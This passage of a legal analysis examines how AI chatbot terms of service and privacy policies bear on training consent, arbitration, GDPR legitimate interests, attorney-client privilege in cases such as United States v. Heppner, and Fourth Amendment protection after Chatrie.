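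Anthropic limited the new rule to "new or resumed chats and coding sessions", so chats that a user never reopened stayed under the old rule. Suppose someone discussed a divorce with Claude in early 2025, when training was off by default, and returned to the same chat a year later to ask one more question. The chat now counts as resumed, apparently including everything written before the change. Few people would expect a follow-up question to have that effect, and they are unlikely to be thinking about the pop-up they accepted months earlier.

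Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) called Anthropic's revision "a quiet change". That seems unfair, because Anthropic announced it publicly and required every existing user to respond to a pop-up to keep using the service. A better criticism is that people who clicked "Accept" without examining the training switch agreed to training. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, recorded that the same revision added device location to the data Anthropic collects automatically. The training switch did not cover this collection.

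### Changing the terms for existing users

Anthropic asked its users to accept new terms. Other companies reserve the right to change their terms by posting a new version. Some US judges won't enforce a company's arbitration clause against its customers if the company reserves this right.

The leading recent example is the Fourth Circuit's ruling of 11 August 2026 on online rent payments. Kaitlyn Trimble, a tenant in Maryland, paid her rent through ResidentPortal, a website run by the software company Entrata, which charged her about $7 each time. She had to tick a box accepting the terms before each payment. When she sued over the fees, Entrata asked for arbitration.

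Entrata's terms could "change from time to time", and users were bound by whichever version was in force on the day they visited the site. Entrata did not promise to tell anyone about a change. If it chose to give notice, it could post the notice on the site, and users would count as having received it.

A contract requires each side to give or promise something. In *Kaitlyn Trimble v. Entrata, Inc*, Judge Thacker (2026) held for the majority that Entrata's promise to arbitrate was illusory, meaning it promised nothing, because Entrata could drop it whenever it liked. Entrata replied that no change to the terms could affect Trimble unless she came back to its site, ResidentPortal, and that she could always pay by check. The majority thought this defied common sense, because Trimble could read a new version only by visiting the site, and by visiting she would already have accepted it.

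The court had reached a similar result in March 2025 in *Johnson v. Continental Finance Company* (Judge Wilkinson, 2025), a case about a credit card company that could change any term at its "sole discretion". Under these rulings, a company can keep the power to change its terms, but it must give customers notice and a chance to leave before the change takes effect.

Judge Rushing dissented in Trimble's case. She read the clause as a limit on Entrata, because the version in force on the day of a visit would govern that visit whatever the company did later. She also noted that a federal judge in Arizona, applying Utah law, had upheld the same terms in 2020. The result depends heavily on the state. According to Ifrah Law's *Amending Arbitration Clauses*, Texas treats an arbitration promise as illusory if one party can escape it by amending the clause, while Illinois lets parties agree that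 one of them may change the terms without notice.

Goldman, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, calls a clause allowing changes without actual notice "a toxic provision for the entire TOS". He thinks the problem is very easy to avoid. Entrata's customers already ticked a box every time they paid, so Entrata could have formed a new contract with them each time.

The ruling offers limited help to users of AI assistants. It got Trimble out of arbitration, but it did not decide whether the fees were lawful. A ChatGPT user who won on the same ground could challenge training before a judge, but would still have to win that challenge. Trimble also relied on a Maryland rule that an agreement to arbitrate needs consideration of its own, usually a matching promise from the company. A company defending a training clause could argue that the user received the assistant itself in return. OpenAI gives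 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, which is much closer to what the Fourth Circuit requires than anything in Entrata's terms.

### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for unfair or deceptive conduct even if no contract dispute goes to court. On 13 February 2024, its staff published a blog post on AI companies that quietly change their terms (Crowell, *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law*, 2024). The staff saw a conflict of interest, because an AI company needs ever more data and its own users are the most convenient source, but its earlier privacy promises stand in the way. The company may therefore want to rewrite those promises without attracting attention.

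FTC staff warned that it "may be unfair or deceptive" for a company to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. They cited two earlier cases. The first was a 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. According to the law firm Loeb, the company had rented customers' personal information to marketers despite promising not to, then changed its policy to allow sharing without telling the people whose data it already had. In 2023, the FTC made a similar allegation against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company, over a change that let it share data with more kinds of third parties.

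In both cases the FTC objected to what the company did with data it had already collected. People had shared the information under one set of promises and could not take it back when the promises changed. A new policy that covers only future conversations, and that users actually see, is much easier to defend. Anthropic's change mostly fits that description. Training on resumed chats is harder to defend, because some of those messages date from when Anthropic had promised not to train on them without an opt-in.

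The FTC's post on quiet changes is a staff warning, not a rule, and the agency's priorities have changed since it was published. Gizmodo reported that in March 2025 the FTC deleted more than 300 posts, most of them published under the previous leadership and critical of large technology and AI companies. The post on quiet changes was still online in 2026. The two cases it describes do not depend on it, but users can't count on the agency to bring another case like them.

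### The European test

Possible legal bases for training on users' conversations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) include consent and the company's own "legitimate interests". AI developers tend to use the second. Of the six companies in the Stanford study, all those that mentioned the GDPR in their policies relied on legitimate interests.

The national data protection authorities work together through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) advised them on how to assess such claims for AI models. The assessment has three steps, and a company must pass all of them to rely on this legal basis.

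The company first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example. The company must then show that it needs the personal data for that purpose. It fails this step if it could achieve the same thing just as effectively in a less intrusive way, such as by using less personal data or none. Finally, the authority weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses.

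People's expectations are an important part of that balance. According to an introductory passage of the GDPR, the authority should consider whether someone could "reasonably expect at the time and in the context of the collection" that the company might use the data for that purpose. So a policy published later can't change what a user could expect when typing the message.

The EDPB also says that a company cannot show that people expected a use of their data merely by including it in the privacy policy and meeting all its other duties to inform them, although leaving it out can be a reason why they did not expect it. The authority has to look at the circumstances, including the kind of service, the relationship between the company and the user, the privacy settings and whether the user had made the data public.

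The company's direct relationship with users helps its case, because it can easily explain to them what it will do. But the conversations are private and often cover health or money, and the EDPB considers that training on financial data may have a serious effect on people. The EDPB also distinguishes between using someone's input to adapt the service to that person and using it to improve the model for all customers. A user who tells an assistant about a nut allergy probably expects it to leave nuts out of the next recipe. The user would need to know more about how these companies work to expect the allergy to end up in the training data for next year's model.

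The EU Court of Justice considered a similar argument in a 2023 case about Meta, which the EDPB cites. The court did not rule out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but it doubted that this interest could outweigh those of users who could not reasonably expect such large-scale processing, especially if the user was a child.

The GDPR's test mostly concerns what users predict will happen to their data, so it becomes easier to pass as people get used to a practice. If every major assistant trains on conversations by default and the public comes to know it, companies can more easily argue that users expect training, although nobody will have asked those users whether they accept it. The balancing step limits this effect because the authority must also weigh the harm to users and their interest in controlling their data.

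Companies can improve their position with safeguards that go beyond what the law requires. The EDPB suggests, for example, an unconditional opt-out that people can use before the processing starts. Under the GDPR's ordinary right to object, by contrast, a person has to give reasons based on their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The EDPB also suggests waiting between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to act.

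### Possible changes to the European test

The EU may soon change part of this law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes it as an attempt to cut costs for businesses. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

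Their text would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, allowing companies to process personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system. People disagree about how much this would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, argues that companies already rely on this basis, that the article would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour, and that the balancing test would survive because it is part of the legitimate-interest rule. The privacy organisation noyb, founded by Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would presume that an AI company's interest outweighs those of users, even for chats and posts from many years ago.

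Going by Cornelißen's description of the wording, his reading seems more natural, since the article refers to the existing rule, which contains the balancing test. But noyb has reason to worry about how the article would work in practice, because a judge could take it as a sign that lawmakers want AI training to pass that test in ordinary cases. The member states also added a reference to the right to object, but noyb points out that people would have that right anyway. The text is stricter on health data and other sensitive categories. Such data could be in the training material only incidentally, and a company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

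None of this is law yet, so the test in Opinion 28/2024 still applies. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

National courts sometimes rule against users under the existing rules. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused, in preliminary proceedings, to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. That ruling helps a company that trains on private conversations only a little, because the EDPB considers whether people made the data public themselves.

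### The companies' case for training on chats

Anthropic said it made the change mainly because conversations help it build systems that detect harmful use more accurately and flag fewer harmless chats, and because they help later models get better at skills such as coding and reasoning. Microsoft, quoted by King and colleagues, argues that more varied real conversations help Copilot with regional languages and cultural references. These benefits are plausible because text from the web does not show how people phrase a request to an assistant, or where they get stuck and have to ask again. Developers have also said that they have already collected as much English text from the web as they can.

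There is also a reasonable argument for an opt-out default. One person's chats make no noticeable difference to a model, so users have little reason to find the setting that allows training and turn it on. If it were off by default, very few people might contribute, even if most would be happy to in return for a better assistant. Having it on by default avoids this problem, and anyone who objects can still refuse.

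The argument works only if most users would be happy to contribute, and a company can't learn that from a setting it chose for them. It also leaves out the risks. King and colleagues note that models can memorise personal details from their training data and repeat them, and that the companies don't mention such risks when they appeal to shared benefits.

Under the European test, a company would also have to show that it needs these conversations, and the companies' own conduct gives an authority reason to question that need. Anthropic developed several generations of Claude while training on users' chats was off by default. According to King and colleagues, Apple does not train on user data. Developers also normally exclude business customers' conversations, although those customers benefit from the improved models. A company could answer that it would fall behind competitors if it alone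 gave up this data, or that volunteers' chats are too few or too unrepresentative. Either answer might be true, but the company would need evidence for it. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Microsoft's statement includes a figure for how much the conversations help.

### What a choice screen adds

A company that shows users a clear screen about training before using any of their conversations has a much better case than one that relies on its privacy policy. Almost nobody opens the policy, but everyone who continues has at least been shown the screen. If users actually read and understand the screen, the company has some grounds to argue that they expected the training.

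Whether clicking "Accept" shows that a user agreed to training depends on the design of the screen. A pop-up that appears when someone opens an assistant interrupts what they came to do, and "Accept" is the quickest way past it. The students whom Nezhad and colleagues watched hardly thought about privacy while they were busy with a task. If the switch that allows training is already on, users who click through in a hurry leave it on. Under the GDPR, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, and a switch that is already on would be hard to distinguish from one. In Europe, a screen like Anthropic's therefore works better as a safeguard in the legitimate-interest balance than as proof that the user agreed.

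The screen could instead have two buttons of the same size, "Use my chats for training" and "Don't use my chats for training". Users would have to pick one, as Anthropic's existing users had to after 8 October, but neither would be selected in advance. The company would probably get less data, but it would learn how many of its users were willing and could show a regulator the result.

Even with this screen, people who change their minds could not withdraw old chats from a model already trained on them. The choice also covers only the person who makes it, but conversations with an assistant often include information about other people. When a user pastes in a friend's email about her illness and asks for help with a reply, the friend has not seen any screen and may not use the assistant at all. Under the GDPR, the company also needs a legal basis for using the friend's data, and the user's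 click can't supply her consent.

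## Does a privacy policy make a conversation with an AI non-confidential?

AI companies cite their privacy policies to defend how they handle conversations, but a policy can also help someone else obtain those conversations. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) relied partly on Anthropic's policy when he ruled that federal prosecutors could read a defendant's exchanges with Claude. He is not the Rakoff who wrote about contracts of adhesion.

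The defendant had claimed both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. A client usually loses the privilege by telling an outsider what passed between client and lawyer. Work-product protection, which under US law largely shields material prepared for litigation from the other side, is harder to lose. People generally give it up only by showing the material to their opponent or making it much more likely that the opponent will get it. A policy that lets an AI company share conversations with its vendors is therefore a bigger threat to privilege than to work-product protection.

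### The 31 documents

Bradley Heppner was the chairman of GWG Holdings, a seller of life insurance bonds, and prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the arguments he might make. His lawyers hadn't asked him to do this. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

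His lawyers asked for the documents to stay sealed. They argued that Heppner had typed in information he had learned from them, that he had made the reports in order to talk to them, and that he had later shared the contents with them. Rakoff ruled against him at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons on 17 February. As far as he knew, no American judge had faced the question before.

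In the federal courts of New York, privilege covers only communications that a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice, intended to keep confidential, and did keep confidential. Rakoff found at least two of these elements missing. Claude is not a lawyer, and "that alone disposes of Heppner's claim of privilege." He also found that the exchanges were not confidential.

The judge thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude to get legal advice. Had Heppner's lawyers told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like an accountant whom a lawyer brings in to help advise a client. But Heppner had acted alone, so he had to show that he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked, it told them to consult a qualified attorney. Giving the reports to his lawyers afterwards did not help Heppner,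 because a document that is not privileged when it is created does not become privileged when a lawyer receives it.

### What the result required

Rakoff could have stopped at the first element if the only claim had been that a chat with Claude is itself a privileged communication. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, think he should have stopped there. They agree with the result but call the ruling on confidentiality unnecessary and harmful.

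They are mostly right, but two of Heppner's arguments needed a further answer. The first was that the documents resembled notes a client writes to show a lawyer. Such notes can be privileged, but Rakoff distinguished them because Heppner had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude." Curl and Kshirsagar suggest that the same material on a legal pad would probably have had no protection either, which is doubtful if Heppner wrote it for his lawyers. The second argument concerned what the lawyers had told Heppner. That information was already privileged, so it doesn't matter that Claude is not a lawyer. In a footnote, Rakoff held that Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic, as if he had told any other outsider.

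Both answers depend on treating the use of Claude as disclosure to a third party. The privacy policy is extra support, and becomes essential only if typing something into an online service is not in itself disclosure. Rakoff and his critics disagree about whether it is.

### How Rakoff used the policy

Rakoff cited Anthropic's privacy policy of 19 February 2025, under which Anthropic collects what users type and what Claude answers, uses these data to train Claude, and may disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". Anthropic could also disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality" in the sense used in privilege law. He added that another judge in his district had recently found that users have no substantial privacy interest in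 conversations they voluntarily disclose to an AI platform that keeps them in the normal course of business.

Some of this reasoning is weaker than it looks. Rakoff described the policy as one "to which users of Claude consent", but on Anthropic's sign-up page that month, people agreed to the terms of service and only acknowledged the privacy policy. The same page advertised an AI "that helps you create in confidence". He also left out that, until Anthropic changed the default that autumn, it trained only on the chats of users who had opted in. He did not mention whether Heppner had opted in, or whether the chats came before or after the change.

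Rakoff also didn't ask whether Heppner had opened the policy. Judges enforcing a contract don't ask that either, but they do examine the sign-up screen to see whether a prudent user would have noticed the terms. Rakoff relied on the published text to decide what Heppner could expect, without examining that screen.

The policy also had no part in how the government got the documents. The FBI took them from Heppner's home under a warrant that his lawyers did not challenge, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Anthropic had disclosed the chats to anyone, only that it had reserved the right to. If reserving that right is enough to end confidentiality, then email is not confidential either, because email providers reserve similar rights.

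This part of the opinion is also hard to reconcile with Rakoff's remark about lawyers directing a client to use Claude. Anthropic's policy would have been the same with or without a lawyer's direction. If it destroyed confidentiality when Heppner acted alone, an instruction from his lawyer could not have restored it, unless the lawyer had also found him a version of Claude whose terms better protected confidentiality.

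Evidence about what users believe gives Rakoff some support. The ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, so a judge could reasonably conclude that many people who type secrets into a chatbot know they are taking a risk. But Rakoff cited no such evidence and drew his conclusion from the text of the policy.

### Two plaintiffs without lawyers

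On the day of Rakoff's hearing, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Detroit ruled for a ChatGPT user in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner, by then representing herself, was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, which demanded "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools". Patti refused the demand. Gilbarco had filed its motion on 23 December, after the 5 December deadline for gathering evidence, and he found the material barely relevant, if at all. Even a timely motion for relevant material would have failed, he ruled, because the material was Warner's work product.

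Gilbarco replied that Warner had given up work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that she could lose it only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if people may be running them in the background. He did not discuss OpenAI's terms. He agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would end work-product protection almost everywhere people now write.

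In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, decided in Colorado on 30 March, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) addressed the privacy question more fully. Archie Morgan, who was also suing a former employer, V2X, without a lawyer, had apparently put some of the company's confidential files into an AI tool. V2X wanted to know which tool and asked for limits on his use of AI. The judge held that the federal rule on work product could protect what Morgan had done with AI. She accepted that the popular assistants collect users' data for training and other purposes, but did not think this removed all expectation of privacy. Nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and she doubted that everyone with a Gmail account had forfeited confidentiality. She thought the case for privacy was, if anything, stronger for chatbots, because their developers design them to be engaging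 and they encourage people to confide in them.

She then barred each side from putting the other's confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract meets certain conditions. The contract must forbid the provider to store what users enter, train on it, or pass it on except where the service requires this. It must also let the user have the information deleted, and the user must keep written proof of these terms. She recognised that this rules out most free and cheap assistants and is hard on people without lawyers. She also required Morgan to name the tool he had used, because he hadn't shown that its name would reveal anything about his strategy.

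So the AI company's terms did not settle whether Morgan could expect privacy for his own thoughts, but they do determine where he may put V2X's secrets. I see no contradiction in this.

 People may take risks with their own secrets that they may not take with somebody else's.

### How far the rulings conflict

| Ruling | Who used the chatbot | Attorney-client privilege | Work product | Role of the AI company's terms |
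|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Criminal defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No | No, because no lawyer directed the work | One reason for finding no confidentiality |
| *Warner* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Not decided | Yes | Not considered |
| *Morgan* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Not decided | Yes, but not for the tool's name | Did not end the protection, but limit which tools may receive confidential files |

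Rakoff and Patti do not conflict on attorney-client privilege, because only Rakoff decided that question. Patti even cited earlier rulings that sharing privileged information with an outsider gives up the privilege, though someone who regards ChatGPT as a tool may not consider it an outsider.

The judges disagree about who can create work product. Rakoff thought the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's reports later affected his lawyers' strategy but did not reflect it when he made them, so Rakoff found them unprotected. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the ruling surprising. Dominguez Braswell pointed out that the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by "another party or its representative", so a party needs no lawyer to qualify. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because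 Heppner had a lawyer but acted independently of him, while Morgan represented himself. But Rakoff rejected an earlier ruling that protected a civil plaintiff's material without proof that a lawyer had directed the work, so he might well have decided against Heppner in a civil case too.

Rakoff did not decide whether using Claude waives protection for existing work product, and his work-product ruling doesn't mention the privacy policy. *Heppner* therefore doesn't contradict Patti or Dominguez Braswell on waiver. But its facts could still matter to that question, because Heppner's adversary was the government and Anthropic's policy allowed disclosure to government authorities. A prosecutor therefore has a better argument than Gilbarco had that the material was likely to reach the other side.

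Some lawyers read *Heppner* narrowly. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the claim that using AI for a legal matter automatically waives privilege. National Law Review attributes the result to two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and argues that changing either would change the analysis. That is correct, but Heppner's privilege claim would still have failed if only the privacy terms had been better, because Claude is not a lawyer.

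### Cloud storage and work email

Curl and Kshirsagar mainly object that lawyers and clients already entrust secrets to outside companies without losing privilege. A law firm can keep privileged files in the cloud if the vendor takes reasonable steps to protect them. The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, says lawyers may send client information electronically if they take reasonable precautions, which include checking the vendor. It has extended this advice to generative AI. Curl and Kshirsagar say that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's, so Rakoff's reasoning could apply to any document that a client writes or stores online.

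They also compare *Heppner* with a New Jersey Supreme Court ruling about an employee who opened her personal email on a work computer. The court held that she kept the privilege despite her employer's policy on monitoring internet traffic. Curl and Kshirsagar take the New Jersey ruling as an example of judges looking at what people expect instead of at policies they may not know about.

Neither comparison would have won the case for Heppner. The New Jersey employee was corresponding with a lawyer, and a law firm's files are privileged before anyone uploads them to the cloud. The comparisons apply better to what Heppner's lawyers had told him, and to clients with more ordinary needs. A client who speaks little English might paste a lawyer's letter into a chatbot to translate it. Under Rakoff's footnote, that client has shared the letter with a third party and may have lost the privilege, while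 a client who hires a human translator keeps it.

Curl and Kshirsagar propose that judges ask whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. This test is better than reading the policy alone, but the policy would still be relevant to the third question. A lawyer vetting a cloud vendor has to read its terms, and a judge could expect a client to take some precautions too, such as turning off training on their conversations. The policy would then be one piece of evidence about how careful the client was, and a judge could give it less weight if the client had no realistic way of knowing what it contained.

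### Is the chatbot a party to the conversation?

The best defence of *Heppner* starts from the difference between storing a document and asking for advice. A word processor keeps what people write, but Heppner wanted a reply and got one, with arguments he might not have thought of himself. That is closer to consulting a well-informed friend, and a friend who is not a lawyer has no legal duty to keep the secret. Curl and Kshirsagar use the same example to explain why the conversation was not privileged.

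Rakoff also considered the argument that Claude is just software and thought it made Heppner's position worse. Quoting an article by Ira Robbins, he wrote that all recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Claude can't owe such duties, so a conversation with it doesn't involve the kind of relationship that privilege protects, whether Claude counts as a participant or a tool.

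This is a good reason to refuse to create a new privilege for talking to AI, but it is weaker as an account of confidentiality. Telling a friend ends a secret because another person now knows it and can repeat it. When someone types into Claude, the people who might learn what they typed are Anthropic's staff and anyone the company shares the data with. How likely they are to see a conversation depends on how the service stores it, who has access and what the company has promised, just as it does for a cloud service. Curl and Kshirsagar add that a document uploaded for storage and one uploaded for an AI to analyse can sit on the same system behind the same safeguards. They acknowledge one difference, which is that the company may train on what users type. Nobody has settled whether a document is disclosed when a model memorises it.

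A privacy policy does not by itself end the confidentiality of a conversation with Claude, whether Claude is treated as a party to the conversation or as a tool. If Claude is a party, typing a secret into it is like telling a friend. Confidentiality ends at that moment, so, oddly, it makes no difference whether Anthropic promises to delete everything or to publish it. If Claude is a tool, the policy is evidence of how secure the tool is.

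### Rulings since the spring

Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) listed only *Heppner*, *Warner* and *Morgan* on 23 April. The Texas Business Court issued the next notable decision, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, on 3 June. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that Judge Grant Dorfman privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations that the plaintiff had withheld. He ruled that conversations a non-lawyer prepares with litigation in mind can be work product under Texas's broadly worded rules, and that sharing information with ChatGPT does not necessarily give up that protection. The plaintiff still had to hand over some pages that did not qualify and disclose which case materials it had given to ChatGPT.

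Dorfman's ruling probably goes further than *Warner* and *Morgan*, because the plaintiff was a company, and companies normally need a lawyer in court. Foley & Lardner describes it as a rejection of *Heppner*, which the firm says held that sharing material with AI waives work product protection. But Rakoff rejected the work product claim because no lawyer had directed the work. The Texas decision also concerned work product, so it doesn't directly help someone claiming attorney-client privilege.

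On 2 December, Jennifer Wieland, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas, ruled that giving an AI agent access to a folder of confidential files counted as submitting them (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb, had agreed to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool. He kept the files on his own hard drive and gave Codex, an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, access to the folder. "Nothing has been uploaded," he told Airbnb's lawyers. Wieland barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay some of Airbnb's costs, but refused to ban AI from the whole case.

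Wieland was interpreting one court order and didn't decide when a client loses privilege. But people increasingly let agents search whole folders, some of which contain letters from lawyers. A judge who followed both Wieland and Rakoff's footnote could find that a client had shared such a letter with a third party, even if the client never pasted it into a chat.

A party to a lawsuit may also have to disclose prompts for reasons unrelated to privacy terms. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling about an expert witness whose team had used AI to choose which documents she reviewed. The judge treated the prompts as part of the basis for her opinions, and the rules on expert evidence require her side to disclose that basis.

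No appeals court is known to have reviewed *Heppner*. A jury convicted Heppner on all counts on 7 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GWG Holdings Chair Found Guilty of Looting $150 Million* (2026). He was still awaiting sentence on 22 October, according to Kelly's *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (2026). Defendants normally appeal after sentencing, so the Second Circuit may get the case. It could avoid ruling on the privacy policy by agreeing that Claude is not a lawyer or by finding that the documents did not affect the verdict.

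## Do the terms count as consent when police, advertisers or contractors see conversations?

FBI agents had a warrant when they took Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude from his home. Police can also demand chats directly from the AI company. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits such a demand only if it counts as a search. Police then normally need a warrant, which means persuading a judge that the chats probably contain evidence of a crime. In cases about email and cloud storage, prosecutors have argued that users gave up this protection by accepting the company's terms.

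### The third-party doctrine

That argument builds on the third-party doctrine, the US rule that people generally lose constitutional privacy protection for information they voluntarily give to others. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment in the cancelled checks and deposit slips his bank held. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same rule to the numbers a man dialled on his telephone. In both cases, the Court reasoned that by giving the information to a company, the man took the risk that the company would pass it to the government.

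Read literally, the doctrine covers everything anyone types into a chatbot. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to apply it to a phone company's records of which cell towers a customer's phone had used over seven days. Those records revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers, and customers had not really shared them, because a phone creates them whenever it is in use. The decision left open whether the doctrine applies when the user has to switch a service on.

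### Opting in to Location History

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned such a service. In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, but the robber seemed to have been on his phone beforehand. They obtained a warrant ordering Google to find every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google used Location History, a feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The company gave police anonymous data on 19 people, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

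A Fourth Circuit panel ruled that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of data he had voluntarily exposed to Google. On that view, police had not needed the warrant. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided, six to three, that the police had conducted a search.

The government had argued that Location History was optional, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, responded by examining how Google got people to turn it on. Google asked them when they opened an account, and again when they set up an Android phone or a Google app. It warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not explain in the prompt how often it would record their location, how precise the record would be, or how it might give the record to the government. Kagan found it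 hard to see how anyone who accepted was "sharing" a full record of their movements in the normal sense of the word.

Kagan also made an argument that doesn't depend on the wording of any prompt. Without it, Google could have weakened its users' constitutional rights by writing a franker prompt. She argued that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or uploading a photo, both of which put private material on a company's servers. If every opt-in gave up protection, people would keep it only for carrying a phone and lose it for using one.

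Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined on this point, treated the opt-in as a real choice. Phones work without Location History, and most account holders don't use it. Alito added that Google tells users, outside the opt-in screen, that it may use their location for advertising and share it with law enforcement, so Chatrie had taken the same risk as the bank customer in *Miller*. He did not ask whether Chatrie had read this. Kagan, by contrast, judged the choice by what was on the screen when people made it.

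Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would abandon the expectation test. He complained that nobody knows whether it concerns the privacy people actually expect (a predictive expectation) or the privacy they should expect (a normative one). He asked instead whether the data belonged to Chatrie. His evidence included Chatrie's agreement with Google, which called the records "your" information and let him edit, export and delete them. Alito cited pages of the case record next to those Gorsuch cited, and found in them a warning that Google might hand the data over.

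The justices sent the question of the warrant's validity back to the Fourth Circuit. Chatrie may lose even if the warrant was invalid, because most of that court's judges had already concluded that the police relied on it in good faith.

### From location data to conversations

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* concerns location data and does not discuss AI chats, but its reasoning helps chatbot users in some respects. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A long conversation with a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage easily belongs in the same group, and it may reveal more than two hours of someone's movements would. Asking an assistant a question is also becoming an ordinary use of a phone.

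The government can answer that AI conversations differ from location data. Kagan said that users had not truly shared their location because they did not want a third party to see or use it, but someone who types a question into ChatGPT does want OpenAI's system to use it, if only to write a reply. Prosecutors could also cite Judge Rakoff's view in *Heppner* that telling Claude something is telling an outsider. *Heppner* was a ruling on privilege, which has its own test, but its reasoning is easy to apply here. Alito thought that Google search histories still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine. He also predicted that the limit to location data would not last.

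Surveys of users could help either side. The ChatGPT users Tran and colleagues questioned tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, and a prosecutor could cite that doubt if the test is what users predict will happen. They also objected to sharing, which matters more if the test is what users are entitled to. Kagan relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment's purpose of limiting police surveillance, and under that approach users' doubts do less damage to a privacy claim. If the right depended on users' predictions, the government could shrink it by teaching people to expect surveillance.

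Even if judges do protect chats, police can still get them with a valid warrant, whatever the company's terms promise.

### Can a private contract waive a right against the state?

Even if judges agree that the Fourth Amendment covers chats, the government can still argue that a particular user gave up that protection by accepting the terms. In *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024), law professor Orin Kerr found that most courts that had recently faced this argument accepted it, though he thinks they were wrong.

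One of the rulings he opposes is *Commonwealth v. Dunkins* (2021). Campus police in Pennsylvania identified a robber from a list of accounts logged in to the wifi in a student residence at the time. The college's computing policy, which every student had to accept, said users should not expect privacy, and the state's supreme court treated accepting it as giving up any right to object. In *United States v. Adkinson* (2019), T-Mobile searched its own records for a customer who had been near two of its stores when they were robbed, and gave the results to the FBI. The Seventh Circuit held, among other grounds, that the customer had consented in advance, because T-Mobile's terms allowed disclosure to protect its property. Judges have used similar reasoning against people who stored child sexual abuse images with Dropbox, Twitter or Microsoft, whose terms banned such material and let the company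 look for it.

Kerr concedes that courts rarely relied on the terms alone. Often the company had searched on its own initiative, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict such private searches. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the Dropbox ruling for that reason, without relying on the terms.

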